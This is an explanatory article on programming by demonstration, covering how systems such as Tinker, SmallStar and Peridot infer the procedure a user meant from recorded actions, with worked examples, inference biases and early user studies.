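# Programming by demonstration and how systems work out which procedure the user meant

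## What programming by demonstration is and why it is ambiguous

In programming by demonstration, a user creates a program by performing a task on a computer, without writing code. A system records the user's actions and turns them into a procedure that works on other data. For example, someone who files a report every month does it once with the recorder on, and the system should then be able to file the next one. Cypher's introduction to *Watch What I Do* (1993), the book in which researchers collected the early systems, identifies David Smith's Pygmalion, from 1975, as the first.

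Programming by demonstration was a response to a change in who used computers. In the 1960s, Cypher writes, users either programmed or had programmers who wrote software for their particular job. Personal computer software was written for thousands of people, so each buyer had to combine general commands to do their own tasks. Before Cypher could enter his credit card charges, he had to choose a menu command, scroll through about 20 accounts to find MasterCard and type the first day of the month. A program written for him would have had one button for all of this. A graphic designer he knew changed the font in a reference book and then had to reshape the boxes around the labels in more than 120 figures.

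Preference settings cover only the needs that a product's designers foresaw, and scripting languages still require programming. In his doctoral thesis, *Programming by Example*, Halbert (1984) attributed the difficulty of programming to the amount of detail in any programming language and the need to plan steps without seeing their effects. Demonstration eases both problems because users give commands they already know and see each one take effect immediately.

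People can now also describe a task in words to a language model. Cypher writes on his home page that these models have made his dream of end-user programming come true. However, *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) recommends demonstrations for tasks where users know what they want but struggle to describe it.

Programming by example, in its narrower sense, means creating a program from pairs of input and output, with no record of the steps between. For example, a person types "Lovelace, A." next to "Ada Lovelace", and the system looks for a rule that turns one into the other. Earlier authors also use the term for programming by demonstration. Halbert does so in his title, and Lieberman treats the two terms as near synonyms in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the collection *Your Wish Is My Command*.

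### Why replaying the actions is not enough

A macro recorder is the simplest tool for programming by demonstration. The user switches it on, performs some actions and switches it off, and a single command then repeats the whole sequence (Cypher, 1993, *The Practical Use of Macro Recording*). It replays the actions literally. A spreadsheet macro that selects fifteen salespeople in cells A1 to A15 would miss the last person on the list after the department hired a sixteenth. A macro that backs up "May Advertisement" by dragging from one screen position to another may drop "Phone Numbers" into the "Price List" folder after the icons have moved.

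Programming by demonstration records particular actions and generalizes them into a procedure that works on other data. Lieberman calls this generalization the central problem of the field. Much of it consists of finding the right data description, Halbert's term for the rule a program uses to pick an object when it runs again. For example, the right description might be "the newest file" when the recording contains only "report_March.pdf".

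Halbert lists four reasons why an object may appear in a program. It may be a constant, the result of an earlier step, a placeholder for something the user will supply on each run, or an object the user picked for its characteristics. The last causes the most trouble, because the user picks by eye. Suppose he wants to delete all his BASIC programs. Typing "delete *.BAS" would state his rule, but if he instead selects A.BAS and A1.BAS in a list that also contains LETTER.TXT, the patterns A\*.BAS, A\*.\* and \*.BAS all fit. LETTER.TXT doesn't narrow the choice, since none of the three patterns matches it. Halbert concludes that a system can guess but "can never be sure".

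### One drag and 24 procedures

The number of possible interpretations grows quickly, as a slightly larger example shows. A user drags "report_March.pdf" into the folder Archive. The file is the third in the list, the newest, and the only PDF, and its name begins with "report". Archive is also the first folder in the sidebar. The drag may be the whole task or one repetition within a longer task. In a second demonstration, the user drags another file to the same place. This file is fourth in the list, again the newest, and a spreadsheet whose name also begins with "report".

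| Part of the procedure | Readings after one demonstration | Readings after two |
|---|---|---|
| Which file | third in the list; newest; the PDF; name begins with "report" | newest; name begins with "report" |
| Which destination | the folder named Archive; the first folder in the sidebar | both |
| How many files | one per run; every file that fits; every file that fits, including subfolders | all three |
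| Procedures that fit | 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 |

More demonstrations may not settle which description the user meant. A demonstration rules out a description only if that description would have picked a different file from the one the user dragged. Let d(s) be the file that description d picks when the folder is in state s. After demonstrations in states s₁ to sₙ, in which the user dragged files x₁ to xₙ, d remains possible if d(sᵢ) = xᵢ for every i. If two descriptions pick the same file in every one of those states, the demonstrations can't distinguish between them, however large n is.

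If this user always files the report right after saving it, the newest file is always the report, so a hundred demonstrations leave the same 12 possible procedures as two demonstrations did. But if a colleague saves an invoice in the folder after the user saves the report, a procedure that archives the newest file will archive the invoice instead.

A varied demonstration can rule out procedures that repeating the same one cannot. If the user moved Archive to second place in the sidebar and then dragged an older report past a newer file, that one extra demonstration would cut the 12 procedures to 3. But the user has to know that such a demonstration is worth giving, and it may never come up in ordinary work. Myers gives a small example of the same difficulty in *Demonstrational Interfaces*. To show that an action should toggle a value, a user has to demonstrate it once with the value on and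 once with it off, because either demonstration alone could also mean always switching the value on or always switching it off. Picking "toggle" from a menu would probably be quicker.

### The kinds of ambiguity

A demonstration can leave it unclear which object the user meant. In Cypher's introduction, a user selects the words "Re: meeting next week" in a mail message. That could mean the subject of this message, the first four words of the subject, everything after the first word of line three, any subject that begins with "Re:", or all subjects that concern next week's meeting. A word processor with no knowledge of memos would most likely record the second through last words of line three, or possibly even "characters 34 through 54". Halbert points out that when a user prints a document in a folder, the program might print that same document every time it runs or print whatever the folder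 holds at the time.

The system must also decide which values are constants and which are variables. Halbert describes a desk calculator by Ian Witten that does this by comparing repetitions. After 2 + 3 ÷ 4 and 2 + 3 ÷ 7, it keeps the 2 and the 3 and prompts the user for the last number on each run. That is sensible here, but the same rule would also treat a number as constant if it only happened to repeat.

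A system also has to separate the relations between objects that the user intended from those that arose by chance. Halbert imagines a user who records a program to print two documents on two printers, on a day when one printer is broken. Both documents go to the same printer, and the recording suggests that they should always do so. Such coincidences are common in drawings. In *Characterizing PBD Systems*, Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby describe a user who draws an arch inside a square of 120 by 120 pixels and makes the last pillar 40 pixels wide and 120 high. They list six descriptions of the pillar's width, among them "40 pixels", a third of the pillar's own height, a third of the square's width, and the width of the other pillar.

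Loops and branches raise a different difficulty, because a recording contains only the path the user took. If a user copies the address cards of Californian customers and skips the rest, the recording doesn't include the test he used to choose them. The same problem arises in *ValiAssist* (2026), where an instructor corrects the feedback that a language model wrote on one student's program and the system applies the correction elsewhere. The correction shows what should change but not in which other submissions, so the instructor has to inspect where the inferred rule holds.

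The system must also infer when a loop should stop. Cypher and colleagues distinguish loops over a set of objects, loops with a counter and loops that run until some condition holds, and the first few passes can look identical in all three. In an example from Myers, a user drags two files ending in ".ps" to the trash, after which a system might offer to delete the rest of the ".ps" files. The user may have wanted that, or may have wanted only to free enough space for a new file.

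All of this assumes that the user demonstrates well. Cypher and colleagues borrow the term "felicity conditions" for what a learner needs from a teacher: show all the work, be consistent, make no mistakes, and do nothing irrelevant. People often break these conditions. Someone who demonstrates how to make text bold and italic on text that is already bold will give only the italic command, so a literal reading of the recording won't suggest the right program. Mistakes are worse for a system that discards every program that conflicts with a demonstration. In the file example, accidentally clicking an invoice once would permanently rule out "name begins with 'report'".

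### Bias, shared features and prior knowledge

Since the examples do not determine which generalization to choose, something else must. In machine learning, bias is a neutral term for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the examples equally well. In a glossary for *Watch What I Do*, Myers, Smith and colleagues explain why a learner needs it. The most specific generalization covers only the examples already seen, and the most general covers everything except what the user has rejected. In the file example, the first would archive only the two files that are already in the archive, and the second would archive the whole folder.

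The glossary distinguishes three kinds of bias. Feature bias is the set of attributes a system can use. A system that could not use sidebar position would have had 12 procedures to choose from after the first demonstration instead of 24. Syntactic bias restricts how descriptions combine attributes. The count of 24 allowed one attribute per file description. If the system may also join attributes with "and", the four attributes give 15 descriptions and 90 procedures, of which 18 remain after the second demonstration. If it may use "or" freely, "PDF or spreadsheet" becomes possible again, as does a plain list of the files seen. Preference-ordering bias ranks the remaining descriptions without removing any, so that the system tries the most likely one first.

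Every bias that makes learning easier also limits what a system can learn or makes particular mistakes more likely. For the arch, Cypher and colleagues sketch some plausible heuristics, such as preferring relations within one object to relations between objects, which select "a third of its own height" for the pillar's width. But Potter and Maulsby's *A Test Suite for Programming by Demonstration* includes an arch task for the same drawing system, Mondrian, in which the columns' width should be proportional to the width of the surrounding box. Both rules give the same width in a square box. In a box 240 pixels wide and 120 high, with pillars still 120 high, the heuristics make the pillars 40 pixels wide, but the task requires 80.

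Learners also differ in where they get evidence about which features matter. Similarity-based learning compares several examples and keeps the features that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack. This is how the second drag removed "third in the list" and "the PDF". This method needs little knowledge of the subject, but the user has to supply the examples, and it cannot distinguish features that always occur together. Cypher and colleagues note that negative examples are also awkward to demonstrate, since it is hard to show that one selected an object because it is not red.

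Explanation-based learning works from a single example, using prior knowledge to explain why the example is an instance of the concept. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) proposed a general mechanism for it. After one demonstration, a system that already knew that offices archive finished reports could explain that the user dragged "report_March.pdf" because it was a finished report, and ignore its place in the list. The generalization is only as good as the prior knowledge, and most systems for programming by demonstration never had a theory from which the right generalization follows. They used rules of thumb like those for the arch, and Myers and colleagues observe that some researchers call this explanation-based learning as well.

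Large models have far more background knowledge, but they still misinterpret demonstrations. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) reports a study in which people taught team tactics by acting them out and talking, and a model that handles both images and text turned these demonstrations into programs. The first programs were about 70% correct on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The model generally captured what people said but often missed what they meant by their movements. Some of the variation probably came from uneven teaching, and team tactics are harder than filing, so the 70% figure is not a reliable estimate for office work.

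Cypher and colleagues compare systems under four headings: uses and users (what the system is for and who works with it), interaction (how the user creates, checks and corrects a program), inference (how the system selects one interpretation), and knowledge (what information it can draw on to do so). The headings depend on one another. For example, a system for a narrow domain can have strong knowledge built in, and a system that asks the user questions needs to infer less.

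The classic systems differ in how they divide the work of identifying the intended procedure between the user and the system. In Tinker and SmallStar, the user specifies what matters. Peridot guesses and asks the user to confirm. Metamouse ranks the contacts between drawn objects to separate intended ones from accidental ones, and Eager highlights the action it expects next. The later systems SMARTedit and FlashFill use the version space, which is the set of all programs in a given language that fit the examples so far.

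Myers's main distinction is between systems that guess and systems that wait for instructions. A system that guesses can do the wrong thing even when the user has made no mistake, and any error that nobody notices becomes part of the procedure. A system that waits for instructions does the right thing whenever the user does, but the user has to do the generalizing. In the early 1990s, Cypher and colleagues thought that neither kind was quite ready for ordinary users, because people regarded the guessing systems as unreliable and could easily get bogged down in instructing the others.

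## Tinker and SmallStar: the user says what matters

Tinker and SmallStar are early systems that rely on the user's instructions instead of inferring what the user meant. Henry Lieberman built Tinker at MIT for people learning to program in Lisp. It dates from 1979, and Lieberman and Hewitt's *A Session with TINKER* (1980) is an early account of it. Daniel Halbert built SmallStar between 1980 and 1984 for office workers who do not program.

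Lieberman and Halbert both had reasons for not letting the system infer what the user meant. Lieberman's *Seeing What Your Programs Are Doing* (1982) argues that any one criterion for choosing among generalizations tends to work only in a limited domain, because people may want to generalize the same example in different ways. Halbert, in *SmallStar*, wanted an alternative for systems where demonstrating several examples is inconvenient or impossible.

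### From Instant Turtle to Tinker

Tinker grew out of a difficulty in teaching children Logo, an educational programming language from Seymour Papert's group at MIT. Children easily learned to type commands such as Forward 100 and Right 120, which made a cursor called the turtle draw a line or turn. But to define a procedure for drawing a triangle, they had to type "To Triangle" and then enter the same commands again. This time the turtle didn't move, because the computer was only storing the commands.

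Lieberman recounts in *Tinker* that a teacher named Cynthia Solomon solved this problem around 1971 with Instant Turtle. It kept a list of every command the child typed, and a new command, Teach, turned that list into a named procedure. A child could draw a triangle, see that it was right and then type Teach Triangle. Lieberman thinks this was probably the first macro recorder.

Instant Turtle's procedures could not take inputs, call other procedures or choose between courses of action. Children who needed any of these had to move to full Logo, where they lost the immediate feedback. Lieberman wanted to keep the feedback in a language as powerful as Lisp.

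A Lisp expression puts the name of a function first and its arguments after it, so (Move-Block Block-A Block-B) moves block A onto block B. Each line in Tinker's main window shows an expression's code and the result of running it on the current example. When the user selects a line as an argument for another function, Tinker uses the result to carry out the step and puts the code into the program. The user can work with particular blocks while Tinker assembles a procedure that applies to other blocks.

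### Teaching Tinker to stack blocks

Lieberman's main example is a procedure called Stack, which puts one block on top of another. Tinker already has Move-Block, but Move-Block doesn't clear anything out of the way.

The user begins with the simplest case, in which nothing sits on block A or block B. She types (Stack Block-A Block-B) as if Stack already existed, marks it as a new example and names the two arguments From and To. Then she types Move-Block and selects the lines for the two blocks, and block A moves onto block B. Tinker stores this step as (Move-Block From To), because the user has said that A and B are only examples of a From block and a To block. A literal recorder would have stored (Move-Block Block-A Block-B) and moved the same two blocks every time.

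In the second example, the user wants to put block X on block Y, but block Z is on X. She could type (Move-Block Block-Z The-Table), which would clear X, but the program would then refer to Z itself. If someone later used it to move a block P with Q on top, it would move Z and leave Q in the way.

Instead, the user applies the function Above to the line for X. Above returns whatever block is on top of another, so the new line has block Z as its result and (Above From) as its code. By selecting this line, she tells Tinker that she picked Z because it was on top of the From block. The blocks move the same way on the screen whether she picks Z by name or by position, so the mistake is visible in the code but not in the demonstration.

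Putting Z on the table is also a stacking task, so the user calls Stack on (Above From) and the table. Stack is now calling itself recursively, and "Stack" could refer to the version she finished in the first example or the one she is still defining. Tinker has her choose whether (Stack Block-Z The-Table) is more similar to (Stack Block-A Block-B) or to (Stack Block-X Block-Y). Nothing is on top of Z, so she chooses the first. Tinker moves Z to the table, and she finishes by moving X onto Y.

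Tinker now has two ways to carry out Stack and needs a rule for choosing between them. It displays the two examples in separate windows and asks the user for a test, which it evaluates in both windows at once. The test has to be true in one and false in the other. The user types (Cleartop? From), which checks whether the top of the From block is clear. This is true of A and false of X, so Tinker can write the conditional. The finished procedure is roughly:

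```lisp
(defun Stack (From To)
  (if (Cleartop? From)
      (Move-Block From To)
      (progn
        (Stack (Above From) The-Table)
        (Move-Block From To))))
```

The procedure applies the same test each time it calls itself. If another block is sitting on Z, it removes that block first, so one example with a single obstacle is enough to teach Tinker to clear a whole pile. Another example teaches it to clear obstacles from the To block. Tinker can then stack one block on another when both have obstacles on top, a case none of the examples included.

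The last move appears twice in the code because two paths that diverge in Tinker never rejoin, as Halbert notes in his thesis. The user therefore has to demonstrate any shared steps in both examples.

### Errors that remain without guessing

Tinker can produce a program that is too general, even though it does not guess. Lieberman's 1982 paper gives an example with alpha-beta search, which game-playing programs use to skip moves that cannot affect their choice.

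In a simplified game, a player chooses between two moves and the opponent then chooses between two replies. The four possible outcomes are worth 4 and 3 to the player after the first move, and 1 and 2 after the second. The opponent will pick the lower value each time, so the first move is worth 3. Once the program has examined the 1, the second move can be worth at most 1, so the program can choose the first move without examining the last outcome.

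The user demonstrates this shortcut, and Tinker writes a procedure that always skips the last outcome. But suppose the values are 4 and 3 after the first move and 7 and 6 after the second. The second move is now worth 6, but the procedure would still return 3. To fix this, the user demonstrates the second case and supplies a test that checks whether the value of the first move is greater than the first outcome of the second move. The test is true in the first case, where 3 is greater than 1, and false in the second, where 3 is less than 7.

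If the user had not thought of the second case, the error would have stayed in the program. She could also have supplied the wrong test. Tinker checks only that a test separates the examples, and many tests can do that. For example, it would have accepted "Is the first outcome of the second move less than 5?", which is true in the first case and false in the second.

Lieberman points out that a Tinker program contains no untested code, because every branch comes from an example. This is an advantage over writing the program first and testing it later, particularly since the user sees the result of each step and can undo a bad one immediately. But a branch may be tested on only one example.

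### SmallStar: recording first and correcting afterwards

SmallStar is a simulation of the Xerox Star, an office system whose screen showed documents, folders and printers as icons on a desktop. The user starts a recorder, does a task and stops the recorder. SmallStar then displays the recorded actions as a program in something close to English, with small pictures for the icons.

Suppose the user moves a document called Treaty out of a folder called Negotiations. SmallStar assigns a data description to every object in the program, following a fixed rule for each kind of object. It describes icons by name, so the next time the program runs, it looks for a document named Treaty in a folder named Negotiations. This works even if the user has deleted the original folder and made a new one with the same name.

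The user may have meant "the first document in the folder" instead. In that case she selects Treaty in the program and opens its description sheet, a form with four main choices:

- NAME finds a document by its name or by a pattern such as "Chapter\*".
- POSITION takes the first or last document in the folder.
- PROMPT asks the user to choose a document each time the program runs.
- ANY accepts any document in the folder.

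She changes NAME to POSITION and selects FIRST, and SmallStar updates the program.

In another of Halbert's examples, a customer orders handsaws by telephone, and the user records a program that copies the part number for "handsaw" from a table of parts into an order form. SmallStar describes the row in the table by its position, row 2, so the program will still copy the part number for handsaws if the next customer wants a different tool. The user has to correct this by changing the description to "the row whose name matches the name on the order form". She can do this without typing code. She selects the word "handsaw" on the form, has SmallStar make a description of that field, and drops the description into the sheet for the row.

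SmallStar also gives a single description to an object that appears more than once. This is usually right, but wrong when the repetition is a coincidence, as with the broken printer. The user can separate the two uses with a menu command called Make Description Different.

Users add loops and conditions by editing too. To empty the Negotiations folder, the user records moving one document, changes its description to ANY, selects the step in the program and wraps it in a Repeat command. She then drops the document's description into a blank in the loop to specify what the loop should run over. Halbert's example of a condition uses a mailing form that specifies fourth-class post, although items under one pound should go first class. The user records changing "Fourth" to "First" and printing the form. She then selects only the steps that make the change, wraps them in an "if" and fills in the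 test that the weight is less than 1.

### When each system needs the information

| What the program needs | Tinker | SmallStar |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs vary | The user names them before demonstrating the steps | The user can set a description to PROMPT |
| How to pick an object | The user builds an expression during the demonstration | The system assigns a default, which the user can edit during or after recording |
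| When to take a different path | The user gives another example and then a test | The user adds a test after recording |
| How to repeat steps | The user makes the procedure call itself | The user adds a loop after recording |

Halbert first tried having users generalize while they recorded. In an early version of SmallStar, before using an icon, the user had to select it and choose from a menu whether the program should later look for one with the same name, in the same location or in the same row, or ask for a similar one. People, including Halbert, often forgot to do this.

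Letting users choose later in the recording would have created a new ambiguity. If someone moved a document from one folder to another and then chose "same position", it would be unclear which folder's position she meant. Halbert also found it "distracting and intrusive" to make users specify these choices during recording, because they were concentrating on the task and might not yet know exactly why they had picked an object. He concluded that it was a mistake to do everything by example, and that recording should stay as close as possible to doing the task by hand.

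The interruptions probably matter less in Tinker, whose users know they are writing a program. They also help the user get the test right, because Tinker prompts for it while both examples are on the screen and rejects a test that gives the same answer for both. In SmallStar, the user can write a condition without demonstrating the other case. That saves her from preparing a second complete example, but she gets less evidence that the condition is right. SmallStar also doesn't require her to review its defaults, so she may not notice the mistake in the handsaw program until the next order.

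### How much the user has to know

Lieberman describes Tinker as perhaps the most general system for programming by demonstration, able to produce any procedure that Lisp can express. Much of this generality comes from letting the user type Lisp. To teach Stack, the user had to know that Above and Cleartop? existed and expressed the distinctions she needed. Lieberman intended Tinker for beginning programmers, but Halbert thought its users should already know how to program in Lisp, even if they had little experience.

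SmallStar's menus remove most of the need for code, but they limit what the user can specify. She can ask for the first or last document in a folder but not the third, and she can't choose a document by its contents. Halbert considered letting people add new kinds of description. SmallStar was not powerful enough for them to do this by demonstration, so they would have needed another programming language, and he thought that having to learn one would undermine the purpose of the system.

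With either system, users have to work out which features of the example matter. Tinker's question about two examples helps them notice that a condition is missing, and SmallStar's sheet reminds them of the common ways to describe an object. Neither system can warn users who have chosen the wrong feature. Later experiments with a system called Turvy tested whether people mention the important features without prompting.

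Lieberman's chapter and his 1982 paper report no user studies of Tinker. He argues for it mainly with worked examples and an analogy with teaching, in which students learn a procedure more easily by following it on a concrete case. The analogy makes it plausible that Tinker would help beginners, but it doesn't show that they can choose good examples or write the tests that distinguish those examples.

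Halbert tried SmallStar with five Xerox employees who used the Star in their daily work, among them a secretary, a technical writer and a product planner. He spent one to two hours with each, going through sample programs and then asking them to think of a task of their own. They usually succeeded, sometimes with a little coaching, and had no trouble understanding data descriptions. Loops were harder for some. One found the word "any" confusing and would have preferred "every" or "all". Another wanted to select the two newest documents in a folder, which the description sheet did not allow. All five said they would use programming by demonstration if the Star had it.

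These results are encouraging, but Halbert stressed that the trials were not rigorous. He taught the participants personally and kept only written notes. He decided against a controlled comparison with Cusp, the Star's own programming language, because its capabilities differed too much from SmallStar's. All five participants had some programming experience, although he had designed SmallStar for people without any, and one said her experience was why she found conditionals easy. The trials also did not measure how often people leave a wrong default in place when nobody is there to help them.

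## Peridot: the system guesses and asks

Peridot is a drawing tool for designing user interfaces. It guesses how the parts of a drawing relate and asks the designer to confirm each guess. Brad Myers completed it in 1987 as part of his doctoral research at the University of Toronto. He built it for designers who do not program. He thought even a readable program text like SmallStar's would be too hard for them to learn, so he had the system propose the generalizations instead.

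Peridot produces widgets, the small components of an interface, such as menus, scroll bars and property sheets. Myers explains in *Peridot* that a recording of the designer's actions would not be enough, because the designer draws a menu with particular words, but the finished menu has to work with any list of words, and its border may have to grow to fit them. Peridot therefore writes a procedure that includes constraints, relations between objects that the program keeps true when one of them changes.

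### From a drawing to a property sheet

Myers's main example is a property sheet where users can tick text styles such as bold, italic and underline. The designer first names the procedure and its parameter, Items, and types an example value for Items, a list of labels that begins with "Bold". She also names an active value, Selected-Props, which is a variable that will hold the ticked styles. Peridot redraws the sheet whenever this variable changes. The example value for Selected-Props is a list containing Italic and Underline.

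She draws a grey rectangle, which will be the shadow of a button, and then a black rectangle over it, a little to one side. The two are roughly the same size, so Peridot asks whether the black one should match the grey one, offset by 9 pixels. She types "y", and Peridot makes the sizes exactly equal. If the grey rectangle later grows, the black one will grow too.

Next the designer draws a white rectangle inside the black one, and Peridot correctly guesses that it should have an even border on all sides. She selects the first element of Items and displays it beside the white rectangle, and Peridot guesses that this label should be centred to the right of the rectangle. The label on the screen is "Bold", but the code refers to the first element of whatever list the program receives. Peridot doesn't have to guess this, because she took the word from the list instead of typing it.

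Finally she copies the whole button to a new position and changes the copy's label to the second element of Items. Peridot asks whether it should display the rest of the list in the same way. She agrees, and the remaining buttons appear.

### How Peridot chooses a guess

Each of Peridot's rules has a test, an action and a question in English. For example, a rule might test whether the centres of two rectangles are in roughly the same place. If they are, Peridot asks whether the designer wants one rectangle centred inside the other. If she says yes, the action adds code that keeps it there. The tests allow some error, so she can draw quickly and sloppily and let Peridot tidy up. People who used Peridot felt this was worth the time they spent answering questions and correcting wrong guesses.

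Peridot has only about 60 rules because Myers wanted to see whether simple mechanisms would be enough. Fifty of them infer graphical constraints, and he added 16 of those after user tests. Most of the additions came from the first few users, and later users needed no new ones, so he expected to add few more.

Whenever the designer draws or edits an object, Peridot tries the tests in a fixed order, which is a preference-ordering bias. The order depends first on the types of object, since a piece of text is more likely than a second rectangle to belong at the top centre of a rectangle. Next, rules that fix an object's whole position and size come before rules that fix only part of them. The order then depends on how common each relation seemed to Myers, with the most common first.

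The white rectangle shows why the order matters. It fits both the rule for an even border and the looser rule that it should be centred in the black rectangle and keep its own size. Peridot proposes the even border first, which is reasonable because a drawing is less likely to pass a stricter test by accident. If the designer wanted only the centring, she answers "no" and Peridot tries other rules. She can also answer "almost", which keeps the rule but lets her change a number in it, such as the 9-pixel offset.

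Several rules can apply to one object. In a menu, the black bar that highlights the current choice takes its left edge and width from a rectangle and its top and height from a word.

### Loops, constants and variables

Peridot proposes a loop as soon as the designer has used the first two elements of a list. The loop would stop at the end of the list. Peridot still has to ask the designer, who might want to display only those two elements.

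Peridot then has to work out which objects to repeat. It expects the designer to draw the two groups one directly after the other, with the objects in the same order and the list element last in each group. It can then count the objects between the two list elements. The Copy command keeps the order the same. If the designer had drawn the label before the white rectangle, Peridot would still propose a loop, but it would ask her to select the objects that belong in it. Myers reports that users didn't notice these restrictions.

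To separate constants from variables, Peridot compares each object in the first group with its counterpart in the second. In the property sheet, the label's text and the vertical positions of the label and rectangles differ, so they become variables. Everything else stays constant. Peridot recognizes only simple kinds of change, and it notifies the designer if it can't work out how a value should vary.

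Peridot must also generalize the constraints. The designer centred "Bold" beside one white rectangle, but "Italic" has to line up with its own rectangle. Peridot therefore generates names for the objects in each pass through the loop and builds the constraints from those names.

Editing a loop is also ambiguous. If the designer changes the fourth button, she might mean to change all of them or to make an exception of that one. Peridot asks which she wants. If she wants to change them all, Peridot restores the original two groups, which she can edit as usual before turning them into a loop again.

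### What the mouse should do

The designer still has to show what happens when someone clicks. She puts a tick in one of the boxes. She is already using the real mouse to give Peridot commands, so she places a picture of a mouse over the tick, with its middle button down, and tells Peridot to generalize from that.

Peridot bases its guess on the tick's existing constraints. The tick is centred in a box that belongs to a loop, so Peridot guesses that the tick should mark items in the loop. If the designer had constrained an object to move inside another one, Peridot would guess that the object should slide over a range, like the indicator in a scroll bar. For anything else, it guesses that the object should blink on and off or move freely. An incorrect constraint can therefore lead to an incorrect guess about the mouse as well.

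Peridot uses the example value to guess how many boxes someone can tick. Selected-Props holds a list, so Peridot guesses that people can select several styles at once, and it puts ticks beside Italic and Underline. If the example value had been a single item, Peridot would have guessed that people could select only one, even though the drawing and the click would be the same. A designer who wanted multiple selection but typed one word as her example would get the wrong guess and have to catch it when Peridot asked her to confirm.

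Peridot also asks about things the demonstration doesn't show. It asks, for instance, whether a click should set, clear or toggle the tick, and the designer types "t" for toggle. She can demonstrate exceptions, for example that the highlight should not appear over menu items shown in grey.

### What the questions cost

Myers reports that Peridot's first guess about a graphical constraint is right about 80% of the time, and that the correct guess is almost always among the first three. Setting up a mouse interaction takes about eight questions, all with one-letter answers.

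As an illustration, suppose that the first guess is right 80% of the time, the second 15% and the third 5%. The average number of questions per constraint is then:

1 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.25

To make the property sheet, the designer answers about five questions about the constraints for the black rectangle, the white rectangle, the label and the tick, one about the loop and eight about the mouse. These 14 or so short answers seem like little effort for a working property sheet, but the number grows with every object she adds.

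Most of these answers are "yes", so a system could save time by applying its first guess without asking. Gilt, a later tool for laying out dialogue boxes, can work this way. Myers, in *Garnet*, describes how it guesses which of the designer's saved styles a new widget should have, such as large bold text centred at the top of the window. In one mode it lists its guesses and asks first. In another it applies the likeliest style immediately, and the designer presses "Try Again" if she wants the next one. With the same assumed percentages, the two methods compare as follows:

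| Which guess is right | Assumed share | Answers if the system asks each time | Presses of "Try Again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 15% | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 5% | 3 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.25 |

"Try Again" needs only a fifth as many responses, but it treats silence as agreement. A designer who is looking elsewhere when Gilt makes a wrong guess will accept it without knowing.

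Myers also tested Peridot with ten people, who each used it for about two hours. Five were experienced programmers, and five were non-programmers who had used a mouse before. After about an hour and a half of guided instruction, they could make a menu of their own design without help. In a separate comparison, six expert programmers programmed a particular menu with whatever tools they preferred. This took them 50 to 500 minutes, while making the same menu in Peridot took 4 to 15 minutes once people had learned the system.

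Myers calls both experiments informal. They are good evidence that non-programmers could make a menu with Peridot, but the time comparison is less clear. Counting the instruction, a first menu in Peridot would take more than 90 minutes, longer than the fastest programmer needed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of guessing, because a version of Peridot in which the designer chose every constraint from a menu might also have been much faster than programming.

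### How much the narrow domain explains

Myers argues that Peridot guesses well because it deals only with user interfaces. He writes that earlier programs that tidied up drawings automatically were unpopular partly because they guessed wrong too often. They had to consider any relation that might occur in a drawing, whereas Peridot considers only those typical of interfaces. He says Peridot also succeeds in separating constants from variables for this reason, since objects in an interface usually change in simple ways.

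This is plausible because most ways of aligning two boxes would look odd in a menu. The left edge, centre or right edge of one upright box can line up with the left edge, centre or right edge of another, which gives nine horizontal alignments. There are also nine vertical ones, so the two can be combined in 81 ways, before counting offsets or sizes. A designer who puts a label beside a box almost certainly wants it centred vertically, so a rule can propose that first. A general drawing, or one with lines at any angle, would have more relations to consider and less reason to prefer one of them.

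Myers says people had trouble seeing what the earlier programs had done and repairing the damage. Peridot, by contrast, asks before it applies a rule, shows the result immediately and lets the designer undo it. Any of these features could explain why people tolerated its mistakes, and Myers's tests did not separate their effects from the effect of its domain.

Peridot's successor, Lapidary, fits the argument about the domain. Lapidary can make widgets and also objects for particular applications, such as the nodes in a graph editor. It does not infer graphical constraints. The designer chooses them in dialogue boxes, because Myers and his colleagues judged, without testing it, that inference was "too risky" for the first version of a practical tool. Myers also says that the simple constraints in Lapidary's menus, which specify how edges, centres and sizes relate, cover the vast majority of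 what typical interfaces need.

A system may also be able to improve its guesses without narrowing its domain. Gilt, like Peridot, is a tool for designing interfaces, but it chooses among styles the designer has defined instead of rules Myers wrote for everyone. Myers expects this to make Gilt's guesses more accurate than Peridot's, although he gives no figures. If a designer always puts titles in the top left corner, her earlier work is better evidence of what she wants than a general rule about titles.

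Guessing can also be useful in a wider domain if guesses are easy to reject. Karsenty, Landay and Weikart (1992), in *Inferring Graphical Constraints with Rockit*, describe a system for building editors for diagrams, circuits and flowcharts. Rockit ranks possible constraints with rules, as Peridot does, but it doesn't ask the designer a series of questions. As she drags an object, the object drifts towards the most likely position, and a symbol and a sound indicate the proposed constraint. She accepts by snapping the object into place, or presses a key to see the next proposal.

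In one example, the designer wants to attach the label "0" to the bottom right corner of a slider. Rockit first proposes to centre the label below the slider, and then to align it with the bottom edge. Both guesses are wrong, but the designer gets past them by dragging the label a little further and pressing the key. A lower success rate matters less when wrong guesses are so easy to correct. But the example doesn't show how often Rockit is right, or whether people notice when it is wrong.

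Peridot's accuracy depends on its limited range. It can make almost all of the Apple Macintosh interface of the time except the parts that use text input, along with many new kinds of widget. But it can't handle objects that the end user creates while the program is running, so a designer can use it to make a palette of circuit symbols but not to define how the symbols behave once someone has placed them in a circuit. Even making a submenu appear after someone chooses a menu item requires a Lisp procedure.

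### When people agree to every guess

Ben Shneiderman, who introduced the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at objects on the screen, objected to systems that guess. He argued that complex inferences take control away from users and make the computer less predictable. Myers replied that modern applications are too complicated for anyone to specify in full, and that proper feedback could overcome these problems.

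Peridot's feedback on every inference did not solve the problem. Myers and Richard McDaniel later reported, in a chapter of *Your Wish Is My Command*, that people tended to answer "yes" to every question, apparently because they assumed the computer knew what it was doing. They don't say how often this happened. Peridot's accuracy may have encouraged the habit, since "yes" is usually the right answer. On the assumed percentages, someone who always accepts the first guess gets each constraint right 80% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all four constraints in the property sheet right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

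The habit also makes the 80% figure harder to interpret. Myers does not explain how he decided that a guess was correct. If he counted the guesses that people accepted, the true figure would be lower.

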